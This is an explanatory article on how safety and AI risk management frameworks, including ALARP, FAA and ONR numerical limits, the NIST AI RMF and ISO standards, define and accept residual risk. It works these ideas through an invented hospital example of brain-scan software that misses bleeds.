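# How risk management frameworks treat residual risk from AI systems

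## What residual risk is and how it is worked out

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its safeguards. For example, a driver can still die in a crash in a car with seat belts and airbags. Regulators of aircraft, factories and nuclear plants used the idea for decades before they had to consider artificial intelligence (AI), and the people who write frameworks for managing AI risk have mostly borrowed it from them. Any such framework has to establish what outcome counts as safe, how much risk may remain, who may accept that risk, and what duties follow once someone has accepted it.

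Most of the vocabulary comes from two documents. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, for people who draft safety standards. The other document, ISO 31073, covers the risks that organisations of any kind face, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces it as an Indian standard. ISO 31073 replaced an older list called Guide 73, which AI documents still cite. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s AI framework, takes its definition of residual risk from Guide 73. There are also more specialised standards, including ISO 14971 for medical devices and ISO/IEC 42001 for organisations that make or use AI.

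### The terms

ISO/IEC defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. NIST also counts harm to groups, communities, organisations and society. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of water on a staircase. The water is the hazard, and the risk is the chance that someone slips on it, combined with how badly the fall would hurt them.

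The probability of harm depends on how likely it is that someone comes near the hazard, that something goes wrong, and that the person fails to avoid or limit the harm. A safeguard can make any of these less likely.

ISO 31073 defines risk more broadly, as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives. Under its definition of risk treatment, an organisation can treat a risk by avoiding the activity, removing the source, changing the likelihood or consequences, sharing the loss with someone else, or knowingly keeping the risk. A hospital that insures itself against lawsuits has therefore treated a risk, even though the insurance makes no patient safer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a survey of unsolved problems in managing risk from the most capable AI systems, relies on Guide 51 instead. It doesn't count transfer or acceptance as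 mitigation because neither reduces harm.

Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards. ISO 31073 has no entry for it, but Ziosi and colleagues describe inherent and residual risk as everyday tools of mature safety-critical industries. The two vocabularies define residual risk in almost the same words, as the risk that remains after reduction measures in one and after treatment in the other. A note in ISO 31073 adds that residual risk can include risk nobody has identified, so any figure for it covers only the part that somebody thought to estimate.

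Three more terms are used in judging whether residual risk is acceptable. Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear residual risk to reach its objectives. An acceptance criterion is the test, in numbers or words, of whether it may accept a given residual risk. A safety goal is an outcome that a safe system must achieve or avoid. Ziosi and colleagues give the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life" and cite the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for it. The FAA's guidance on aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets a narrower goal, which is that no single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition. By this the FAA means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. A single failure that kills one passenger would breach the goal as Ziosi and colleagues word it, but the FAA puts one death in a separate, less strict category.

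ISO and IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so something can be safe and still carry some risk. They advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because a buyer may take "safety" as a promise that there is no risk. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. That definition leaves open who finds out what those values are.

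### The cycle

Risk management is a repeating process. The organisation first sets its goals and criteria by writing down what it wants to avoid and how much risk it would accept. It then works out who will use the product, including people more vulnerable than the average buyer, what they will use it for, and how they will predictably misuse it. It uses this to list the hazards, from installation through to disposal, then estimates the risk from each one and compares the estimate with the criteria.

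If a risk does not meet the acceptance criterion, the organisation reduces it and estimates it again. The second estimate is easy to skip but important, because a safeguard may work less well than its designer hoped or introduce a new hazard. The organisation repeats these steps until either the remaining risk meets the criterion and someone with the authority to accept it does so, or no available measure reduces the risk enough and the organisation withdraws the product or never launches it.

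Under ISO 31073, accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. ISO/IEC also call for review of the tolerable level of risk itself, particularly when new technology or knowledge makes an improvement affordable. A residual risk that an organisation rightly accepted five years ago can therefore be intolerable today, even if the product has not changed.

To reduce a risk, ISO/IEC put safer design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Design comes first because a design change is part of the product and so tends to keep working. Guards break, and people bypass them. Instructions work only if people read, remember and follow them. Manufacturers therefore may not use a warning in place of a guard they could have fitted, or a guard in place of a design change they could reasonably have made.

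For software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, safer design might mean retraining the model on more scans with small bleeds, or building it to reject images from scanners on which it performs badly. Having a doctor reread the scans is a protective measure. A statement in the manual that the software misses some bleeds is information for users, and it will do little to help a tired radiologist working at night.

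### A worked example

The following hospital and all its numbers are invented. Its software reads 100,000 brain scans a year, of which 1,000 show a bleed. It misses 8% of the bleeds, or 80. One missed bleed in five causes serious harm, so 16 people a year suffer it:

100,000 × 1% × 8% × 1/5 = 16

That is the inherent risk from this one hazard. The hospital then has a second reader check the scans that the software has passed as clear, and the reader catches three quarters of the missed bleeds. Twenty misses remain, and with them four people seriously harmed:

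16 × 1/4 = 4

The residual risk is four people harmed a year. This figure depends heavily on the second reader catching three quarters of the software's misses. If the reader catches only half, eight people are harmed. The reader may well do worse than in a trial, because the faint bleeds that the software misses are likely to be the ones that people miss too, and a reader who knows that the software found nothing may look less hard. The same problem arises in aircraft with back-up systems. The calculated probabilities often assume that failures are independent, and the FAA recommends separate studies to check whether they are.

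The number of harms also varies by chance. If harms occur independently, a hospital with a true average of four a year will see eight or more in about one year in twenty, even if nothing has gone wrong beyond what the estimate already covers. The second reader may raise false alarms that send healthy patients for further tests, which is a different hazard and needs to be recorded separately.

Even if the figure of four is exactly right, it does not show whether the software is safe enough to use. The drop from sixteen to four shows that the safeguard works, but a large reduction from a bad start can still leave too much risk. The hospital cannot judge whether four is acceptable because it went straight to measuring and never wrote down a criterion.

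### Rules for accepting what remains

British workplace safety law relies on a rule known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Its classic statement comes from a 1949 coal-mining case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and excused the mine owner only if there was "a gross disproportion between them". HSE stresses that this test deliberately favours adopting the safety measure. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an organisation adopts a measure if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, it adopts the measure unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit, so it may have to spend more than the benefit is worth. The larger the initial risk, the greater the disproportion it may have to accept.

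Suppose the hypothetical hospital could add a third check for £200,000 a year and reduce the number of people harmed each year from four to two, at a cost of £100,000 for each person spared. Under ALARP, the hospital must add the check unless it can show that this cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE considers £1m plainly excessive to save five workers from bruised knees, but plainly not excessive to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. It says there is no simple formula for cases in between.

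In most workplaces, nobody weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it. Inspectors compare what an employer does with recognised good practice, and a stricter control does not become good practice merely because a few employers have adopted it. HSE accepts that in some cases, including new technology, there may be no relevant good practice, and the employer then has to weigh risk against sacrifice from first principles. This will often be the case for AI systems.

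ONR, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, calls duties of this kind goal-based, meaning that they set a test of reasonableness and leave the method to the organisation. That freedom has led to a long argument about what is reasonable. Seventy-seven years after the coal-mining judgment, the UK government issued nine principles on how to apply ALARP and a related rule for environmental protection in the nuclear sector. ONR's *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) welcomed them. HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001.

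A stricter rule requires risk to be reduced "as far as possible", whatever the cost. The court in 1949 marked the difference when it called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible". Under the stricter rule, the hospital would have to add the third check whether it cost £200,000 or £20m. The rule's appeal is that nobody can give up a patient's safety to save money. But it is hard to know when to stop, because there is nearly always one more check to add and, as HSE observes of risk in general, only stopping the activity removes it entirely. Anyone who applies the rule has to say what "possible" covers, which can reopen arguments about cost.

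Comparing a new system with what already exists avoids the question of cost. European transport regulators use a principle called *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), roughly "overall at least as good". As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a new system must not bring more risk than the existing state of the art. Whether the same software passes therefore depends on the baseline. If the hospital's radiologists, working without software, missed 3% of bleeds, that would be 30 misses and six people harmed, so the new arrangement, with four people harmed, would pass. If they missed 1.5%, three people would be harmed and the new arrangement would fail. Some AI developers use the related idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline.

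An organisation can also weigh the remaining risk against the benefit. If the software finds bleeds an hour sooner and so spares 30 patients serious harm, harm to four may seem acceptable. ISO/IEC allow judgements of tolerable risk to consider such factors, including a product's suitability for its purpose and its cost-effectiveness. But the four who are harmed are not the people who benefit, and nobody asked for their consent. A product with large benefits can also pass this test while its maker omits a cheap safeguard, which is a good reason to require risk reduction before weighing benefits. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high and harms are hard to quantify, as they often are with AI.

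### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

The simplest kind of criterion is a numerical limit, such as those used in aviation. Under FAA guidance, each catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability per flight-hour on the order of one in a billion or less. The limits are looser for less severe failures, at one in 10 million for a "hazardous" condition, which may kill a small number of people, and one in 100,000 for a "major" condition, which may injure passengers.

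The circular is guidance, and a manufacturer may propose another way to show that it complies with the rule. Meeting the figure is some evidence of compliance, but it may not be enough, and it never is if experience shows that the failure can occur. With narrow exceptions, a failure that a single fault could cause does not qualify, whatever its calculated probability. The FAA also says the figures are not its goals or expectations for accident rates.

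Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two lines where the FAA uses one. Risk above the upper line is unacceptable. Risk between the lines is tolerable, provided the operator has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable. Risk below the lower line is "broadly acceptable", and inspectors stop pressing for improvements. ISO/IEC, by contrast, treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. The upper line for the risk of death from all causes connected with an undertaking is one in 1,000 a year for a worker and one in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. The lower line is one in a million a year for both. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft revision of its guidance to inspectors, sets further lines for radiation accidents. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), consultation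 on the draft closed on 18 September 2026 and the final version is due in December.

| What the figure covers | Upper limit | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| FAA: each catastrophic failure condition | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight-hour | none |
| ONR draft: one person's risk of death from accidents | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| ONR draft: any single accident that gives someone on site a dose above 2,000 millisieverts | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
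| ONR draft: all accidents at a site that kill 100 people or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10,000,000 a year |

These lines, too, are less rigid than they look, since they have no legal status and the legal duty remains ALARP. An old plant whose risk is above the upper line may keep running if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term, though inspectors should then look for a plan to reduce the risk as soon as reasonably practicable. The ONR (2026) draft replaces the phrase "numerical targets" with "risk indicators".

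Ziosi and colleagues quote the one-in-10,000 and one-in-a-million figures per plant-year, whereas the ONR draft gives them as the yearly risk to an individual. The difference matters because a plant with thousands of neighbours could meet the figures under one definition but not the other.

The choice of unit can change whether the risk to the hospital's four people looks tolerable. Four people among 100,000 patients with one scan each is a risk of one in 25,000, which would fall in the tolerable band if the nuclear thresholds were applied. But if only the 1,000 patients who have a bleed are counted, the risk is one in 250, far above the upper limit. This is a rough comparison, since the nuclear thresholds apply to deaths and the hospital's figure is for serious harm. Averages over time can also mislead. A yearly figure may obscure a month of very high risk after a faulty software update,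 and ONR tells inspectors not to accept a period of heightened risk merely because it averages out.

Developers of the most capable AI models seldom set limits in this form. Ziosi and colleagues find that these developers mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for measured risk. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers predetermined safeguards.

### Adding up the remainders

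The one-in-a-billion figure began as a slice of something larger. In the 1960s, as the FAA tells the story, British officials preparing to certify the Concorde supersonic airliner put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours. They guessed that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, and concluded that all such faults together should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total directly proved onerous. So they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and divided:

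1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

So the limit for each failure keeps the total risk within the original allowance only if the assumption holds. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would pass every individual test but have three times the total risk originally allowed.

The hospital could have the same problem. Suppose it adopts a criterion that no single hazard may seriously harm more than five people a year. Missed bleeds harm four, false alarms that lead to needless operations harm three, delays to patients whose scans wait behind flagged ones harm four, and software outages harm two. Each hazard meets the criterion, but together they harm 13 people a year. The hospital's board might have set an overall limit of ten if anyone had asked it for one.

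The remedy is a second criterion for the overall residual risk, meaning all the remaining risks of a system taken together. The ONR draft, for example, sets a limit for any single accident and separate limits for a person's total risk and for a facility's accidents combined. But the 13 is a fair sum only if all four hazards do the same kind of harm and no one is counted twice. If a system can also leak medical records, or serve one group of patients worse than another, someone has to decide how those harms compare with a missed bleed before adding them together.

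The total also depends on whether it covers one hospital or every hospital that uses the software. Each hospital (a deployer, in the language of AI regulation) sees four people harmed by missed bleeds in a year. The company that develops and sells the software (the provider) supplies 500 such hospitals, so its total is 2,000. Aviation regulators count at the provider's level. The FAA wants convincing evidence that a failure will not happen in the working life of any aeroplane of a given type before it calls that failure "extremely improbable".

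## The NIST framework: each organisation sets its own tolerance

NIST publishes measurement standards and technical guidance, but it does not license AI products or fine the companies that make them. In 2020 Congress directed it to produce guidance on managing AI risk, which it published as the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's introductory web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

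NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes a voluntary framework for organisations of any size in any sector, so the same text has to serve a hospital that uses AI to read brain scans and a shop that uses it to recommend shoes. This breadth explains much of NIST's approach to residual risk, in which each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate and then checks whether its systems stay within that limit.

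### What counts as safe, and who can suffer harm

NIST takes its safety goal from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness. According to the definition quoted in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an AI system should not endanger human life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions".

A hospital that defines those conditions as scans from the two scanner models it has tested can call its software safe even if the software fails on scans from a third. The word "endangered" is harder to apply, because the definition doesn't specify how much risk counts as endangering someone. Unlike Guide 51's definition of safety, TS 5723's makes no allowance for tolerable risk. Read literally, it would make any software that ever misses a bleed unsafe.

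NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) chapter lists the outcomes an organisation should achieve. Under one of them, MEASURE 2.6, the organisation shows that the system is safe, that its "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that it can fail safely. NIST cannot mean "free of all danger" by "safe", because there would then be no residual safety risk to compare with the tolerance. Its definition of "safe" doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, so the organisation's tolerance has to supply one.

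NIST counts harms that its definition of safety doesn't cover. These harms can affect individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet, and they include threats to civil liberties and rights. A recruitment program that wrongly rejects qualified women may endanger nobody's life, health or property, and so could meet the safety goal. NIST deals with that harm under fairness, which, like privacy, is one of its seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. An organisation that records only its remaining safety risks will therefore leave out much of what NIST counts as residual risk.

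The characteristics can also conflict. Techniques that protect patients' privacy can make a model less accurate when data are scarce. NIST says that analysis can reveal such a trade-off but not settle it, because the answer depends on the values at stake. NIST comes closest to ranking harms when it advises that risks of serious injury or death call for the most urgent attention and the most thorough process. The hospital can use that advice to decide which risk to look at first, but the advice sets no limit on how many serious injuries it may accept.

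### How much risk may remain

NIST says that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". An organisation should follow any limit that the law, a regulator or its profession has set. If there is none, it should "define reasonable risk tolerance" for itself.

NIST doesn't explain "reasonable". British safety law uses a similar word, but the coal-mining judgment of 1949 established what it means, and an employer who gets it wrong can end up in court. Under the NIST framework, two hospitals using identical software could set different limits for missed bleeds, one at two people seriously harmed a year and the other at twenty, and both could say they follow the framework. NIST expects tolerances to differ, since organisations have different priorities and resources, and to change over time.

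NIST also acknowledges that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some contexts where people have not worked out how to specify a tolerance for an AI risk. The method therefore depends on having a limit, as the hospital found when it measured its risk before setting a criterion.

NIST says that trying to remove all risk can be counterproductive, because no organisation can eliminate every failure, and one that tries may waste resources it needs elsewhere. The hospital could spend its whole safety budget trying to prevent the last few missed bleeds and have nothing left for software outages. This is a good argument for setting priorities, but it doesn't show that any particular residual risk is acceptable. A manager who wants to stop early could cite it as easily as one who has done everything sensible.

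NIST does describe some risks that no organisation should take. Where the risk is unacceptable, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage it sufficiently. Its examples are significant impacts that are imminent, severe harms that "are actually occurring", and catastrophic risks.

These are hard to apply as limits set from outside the organisation. The hospital's software still leaves four people a year seriously harmed with the second reader in place. Severe harm is actually occurring, so on a literal reading the hospital should switch the software off, and much of medicine would have to stop for the same reason. If the phrase covers only harm beyond what the hospital tolerates, it adds nothing to the hospital's own limit. Perhaps NIST means severe harm that an organisation did not foresee or cannot control, which would be a useful rule, but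 it doesn't say so.

A comparison with people might help, since radiologists miss bleeds too. NIST says that managing the risk of a system that assists or replaces human work requires a human baseline, but it lists setting one among the unsolved problems of measurement because AI systems do the work differently from people. For example, software that misses fewer bleeds overall may still miss some that any radiologist would have caught.

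### Two definitions that can give different totals

NIST defines residual risk twice. Its chapter on framing risk defines it as the risk that remains after treatment, while MANAGE 1.4 in the Core defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". The Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions for each outcome, comes close to adding a third definition in *Manage*, the section on responding to risk, which uses the term for documented risks that an organisation chooses to accept or transfer.

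These definitions differ when an organisation reduces a risk without eliminating it, which is what usually happens. The table applies the two formal ones to the hospital's four hazards, with "unmitigated" taken to mean a risk that nobody has reduced.

| Hazard | What the hospital does | Serious harms a year after treatment | Serious harms a year from unmitigated risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bleeds | Adds a second reader, who cuts 16 harms to 4 | 4 | 0 |
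| False alarms that lead to needless operations | Accepts the risk | 3 | 3 |
| Delays for patients behind flagged scans | Accepts the risk | 4 | 4 |
| Software outages | Makes the supplier pay compensation | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 13 | 9 |

If the board has set an overall limit of ten, the hospital fails under the first definition and passes under the second, even though its patients' care is the same.

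The second definition, read this way, also rewards token safeguards. If a manager sends staff a memo about delays that changes very little, the hospital can still call that risk mitigated and report a total of five. NIST partly guards against this in the Playbook, where it suggests that organisations also record risks "subject to minimal mitigation". A hospital that followed this suggestion would record the delays but not the missed bleeds, because a second reader who finds three quarters of them is more than minimal mitigation, even though four people still come to serious harm.

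On a more charitable reading, "unmitigated risks" means the unmitigated part of every risk, so missed bleeds contribute four and both totals are 13. NIST probably meant this, and an organisation that uses the framework would do well to write this reading into its procedures. NIST doesn't say which definition applies when an organisation compares residual risk with its tolerance at MEASURE 2.6.

The outages raise a separate difficulty because NIST took its first definition from ISO's vocabulary for organisational risk, which counts sharing a loss as treatment. A hospital that thinks mainly of its own finances could say that the supplier now carries the risk of outages, and report 11 instead of 13. But the Playbook keeps transferred risks on the list, which is better because making the supplier pay for the loss does not help the two patients.

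The word "sum" gives MANAGE 1.4 one clear advantage, because it points the organisation towards overall residual risk. Under the other definition, a team can assess one hazard at a time and never add up the results.

### One risk through the four functions

The Core has 72 outcomes grouped under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. In Map, the organisation works out what a system is for and whom it could affect. It tests the system in Measure and responds to the risks in Manage. NIST doesn't require this order, and it lets organisations choose which outcomes to pursue. It also says they can use as many or as few of the Playbook's suggestions as they find useful.

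Suppose the hospital applies the whole framework to missed bleeds. Under Govern, it writes down who does what and how it will retire a system safely. Its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, as GOVERN 2.3 provides. In its Playbook for this function, NIST suggests aligning risk management with applicable legal standards, so the hospital's lawyers look for a legal limit on missed bleeds. In this example they find none, so the hospital has to set its own.

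MAP 1.5, part of the framework's Map function, calls for the organisation to determine and document its risk tolerances. The hospital sets its tolerance at five people seriously harmed a year from any one hazard. It also estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, and NIST suggests drawing on similar systems, public incident reports and people outside the development team to do this. The hospital already has its estimate of four people a year, which assumes the second reader performs as expected.

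At the end of Map, the organisation makes an initial "go/no-go" decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the American advocacy group the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), highlights two of NIST's recommendations for this stage. An organisation should prefer a solution without AI when that is more trustworthy, and it should stop deploying a system that exceeds the organisation's maximum risk tolerance. So the hospital should at least consider hiring another radiologist instead of buying the software, but it decides to go ahead with the software.

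In Measure, the hospital checks its estimate. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook's chapter on testing, suggests setting acceptable limits for the distribution of errors as well as for the average, because an average can hide high error rates in some cases. For example, an overall miss rate of 8% could be 5% on new scanners and 20% on old ones. The chapter also suggests testing the system under stress and in conditions like those of past incidents and near-misses. Under MEASURE 1.3, regular assessments should involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system.

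In the hospital's trial, the second reader catches only half of the missed bleeds. That leaves an estimated eight people seriously harmed a year, above the tolerance of five, so the system fails the comparison at MEASURE 2.6. Staff discover that readers look less carefully once they know the software has found nothing, so the hospital hides the software's result until the reader has finished. In a second trial, the readers catch three quarters of the missed bleeds, and the estimate falls to four.

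Under MANAGE 1.1, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed. NIST describes formally weighing negative risks against benefits as standard practice at this step. The hospital can reduce the risk further, transfer it, avoid it by not using the software, or accept it. It accepts the four, which creates several duties.

First, MANAGE 1.4 calls for organisations to document residual risks to "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users". The Playbook adds that an organisation should have a procedure for disclosing these risks and should tell those users about known limitations, requirements for safe operation and suggested warning labels. The supplier would therefore tell the hospital about the 8%, and the hospital would tell its radiologists. But the patient is neither the acquirer nor the end user. Two other parts of the Core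 do include patients, but after something has gone wrong. Under MANAGE 4.3, organisations communicate incidents and errors to affected communities, and under MEASURE 3.3, those communities have a way to report problems and appeal.

Monitoring continues for as long as the hospital uses the software, because the hospital's patients or scanners may change and the software's performance may drift. NIST suggests continually comparing safety data with the tolerance, and the Playbook repeatedly advises organisations to decommission systems that exceed it. NIST's other reasons for switching a system off include risks that the organisation lacks the capacity to reduce and an imminent risk that nobody can fix in time. The hospital should also keep a backup, because radiologists who have relied on the software for three years may struggle if it suddenly becomes unavailable.

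In 2024 NIST supplemented the framework with a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content (NIST, 2024). The working group behind the profile concentrated on governance, the provenance of content, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents, according to the text reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*. NIST planned to cover more of the Core's outcomes in later revisions. The profile would matter to the hospital if the supplier added a language model that drafts radiology reports and occasionally describes a bleed that isn't there. The hospital would get advice on testing the tool before launch and reporting its mistakes afterwards, but it would still have to decide how many invented bleeds to tolerate while the tool was in use.

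### Who accepts the risk

The Core calls for a decision twice, after Map and at MANAGE 1.1, but NIST doesn't name the person who makes it. Under GOVERN 2.3, "executive leadership" takes responsibility, and in the Playbook, NIST suggests documenting the "go" and "no-go" decisions of "accountable parties". This most naturally means that the hospital's executives accept the residual risk themselves or delegate that decision to someone who answers to them.

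NIST recommends, as best practice, that the people who build and use a model should not be the ones who verify it. The Core has no matching provision for the person who accepts the residual risk, so an executive whose bonus depends on the launch may also decide that four injuries a year are tolerable. MANAGE 1.1 doesn't mention tolerance, so an organisation that adopts only some of the Core's outcomes could approve a system there without comparing its residual risk with its tolerance, as MEASURE 2.6 calls for.

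A more basic objection is that the organisation sets a limit on risk that other people bear. If a hospital tolerates too many missed bleeds, its patients bear the risk of brain damage. The definition of risk tolerance as a readiness to bear risk therefore suits missed bleeds much less well than financial risk, where the hospital would lose its own money.

Under NIST's GOVERN 5.1, organisations collect and consider outside feedback on how their systems might affect individuals and society. NIST also says that a broad set of interested parties should inform the decision to deploy. But MEASURE 1.3 weakens these provisions, because it has organisations consult affected communities about their assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A company with a high tolerance for risk may therefore conclude that it need not consult the people most likely to find that tolerance too high.

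The reply to the objection is that NIST had little choice. No single tolerance could suit brain scans, shoe recommendations and fraud detection, and an agency without regulatory powers should not decide how many injuries the public must accept. Legislatures and regulators can decide that for each sector, and NIST tells organisations to follow their rules first. This can work well, as it does in aviation, where a company that builds an aircraft system doesn't need to invent a tolerance for catastrophic failures because the FAA's guidance already sets one.

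That is a fair answer to the complaint that NIST set no figure, but a less convincing defence of how little NIST asks about how organisations choose theirs. NIST could have recommended that organisations publish their tolerances, or that someone without a stake in the launch approve them, without setting a different number for each industry. The reply also holds only where sector rules exist.

Banking ought to be a favourable case, because regulators send examiners to inspect US banks. In 2026 the federal supervisor of national banks gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in areas such as lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service. Its general idea is that controls may need to be stronger where a failure would do more damage. A simple program that can move money could therefore pose a greater risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

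But the supervisor doesn't set a limit on the risk from AI, and it doesn't require a bank to set a separate one or to add up its AI risks. Examiners treat AI as something that can change the risks a bank already has, such as operational, compliance and credit risk, and the bank manages these under its existing risk framework. So a bank that follows NIST's advice and turns to its regulator for a tolerance still has to rely on its own policies.

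The bank does get an outside check, which the NIST framework alone would not provide. Examiners can review its controls and question its judgement, and lending law applies whether a person or a program turns down a loan. But these protections do not fully cover some harms. If a fraud filter wrongly freezes a customer's account over a weekend, she may be unable to pay for food or a train home. The bank still has wide discretion over how many such mistakes it will tolerate to catch more thieves.

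NIST is working on guidance for other high-stakes settings. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a profile of the framework for critical infrastructure, where operators increasingly use AI in industrial control systems as well as in office software. Such a profile can make the general advice more specific, but NIST would still lack the authority to impose a limit on a water company or a power station. The operators' regulators would have to decide whether to set one.

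### The revision

NIST always intended to revise the framework, and in 2023 it expected to hold a formal review by 2028. But in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST notes this instruction above the framework's executive summary.

The passages on risk tolerance, residual risk and when to stop deployment don't mention any of those subjects, so the instruction does not require NIST to change them. It could still lower the residual risk that organisations report without making their systems any safer. Many will consult NIST's text when they list possible harms, and they are less likely to record a harm that the text no longer mentions.

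On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) announced a draft of its "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" and asked for public comment. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use instead of AI. NIST calls the draft the successor to AI RMF 1.0, and under the numbering scheme it adopted in 2023, the first digit changes only for a major revision. The picture in the announcement shows the same four functions as version 1.0: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST plans to update the Playbook only after revising the framework.

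## ISO standards: an organisation's risk and a product's risk

NIST took one of its definitions of residual risk from an ISO vocabulary written for organisations. In ISO's safety standards for products, "risk" means something else, though both kinds of standard use the terms risk criteria, risk assessment and residual risk. A company that follows one standard of each kind can therefore end up with two lists of remaining risks that barely overlap.

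### One word, two meanings

ISO 31000 gives general guidance on managing risk in any organisation. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts that guidance to AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages the AI it makes or uses. All three use the broader definition of risk, the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whereas ISO 14971, like Guide 51, focuses on the probability and severity of harm. In its final draft of new guidance for medical devices, ISO (2026) notes this difference and describes the broader definition as useful for organisational or business risk.

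Suppose the company that makes the brain-scan software launches a new version six months late. The lost sales are a risk to the company's objectives, but the delay might not injure anyone. Now suppose the software misses a bleed and the patient is seriously harmed, but the family never learns that a program read the scan, so the company faces no lawsuit, complaint or cancelled contract. ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the current edition of ISO 14971, excludes business risk, so the company would record the missed bleed under it but not the late launch.

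A company can narrow the gap by making patient safety one of its objectives under ISO 31000, but it then has to weigh safety against its other objectives, such as growth. According to the British Standards Institution's *Relation of BS EN ISO 14971 with other standards*, ISO 31000 is "not suitable" for managing risks in product development unless someone carefully translates it for the product. ISO 14971 is that translation for medical devices.

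### ISO/IEC 42001: managing the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is one of the standards on organisational risk, but it covers harm to outsiders more explicitly than ISO 31000. An organisation first sets risk criteria to distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then identifies its AI risks and estimates how likely each one is and its potential consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies.

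The organisation then draws up a treatment plan. It decides how to treat each risk, chooses the controls it needs, and checks them against the standard's reference list in case it has overlooked any. It also has to justify the controls it includes and those it leaves out. For missed bleeds, the hospital's plan might include the second reader, a rota that always keeps one on duty, and a monthly check of how many bleeds the readers catch.

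Managers designated by the organisation must then approve both the plan and the residual risks. This is stricter than the NIST framework, under which an organisation could approve a system without anyone explicitly accepting the risks that remain. But the hospital chooses the managers, so it could still designate an executive with a stake in the launch.

The organisation must also assess separately how each AI system could affect individuals, groups and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. In the case of the family who never find out, this assessment should cover the patient's injury even though it costs the organisation nothing. The organisation must document the results and consider them in its risk assessment, but no level of impact obliges it to stop. Managers can therefore consider a serious impact and still approve the system.

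An organisation can pay an independent certification body to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate is evidence that the organisation has the required process and that the auditors found it in use. An auditor can fault a hospital for having no risk criteria, for not getting its managers' approval of the residual risks, or for ignoring its own risk treatment plan. The hospital would have to correct these failings to keep its certificate.

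The auditor doesn't run the software on new scans to count the bleeds it misses. Two hospitals could hold identical certificates even if managers at one approved a residual risk of four serious injuries a year and managers at the other approved forty. A certificate may also cover only part of an organisation. To judge how much risk remains, a person needs to know what the certificate covers, what criteria the organisation set, and which residual risks its managers approved.

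### ISO 14971: managing the product

ISO 14971 is for manufacturers, so the company that makes the software applies it, not the hospital. Jos van Vroonhoven, who leads the working group behind the standard, writes in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (2022) that the process begins with the company's top management, which must define a policy for setting acceptance criteria. The policy has to take account of regulations, relevant standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of the people affected.

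The company writes the criteria for a particular device into a plan before it evaluates any residual risk, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the result. Many companies use a chart of probability against severity, but van Vroonhoven stresses that a chart alone is not enough. Suppose the company's criteria are that no single hazard may seriously harm more than three people per 100,000 scans and that the software must prevent at least twice as many serious harms as it causes.

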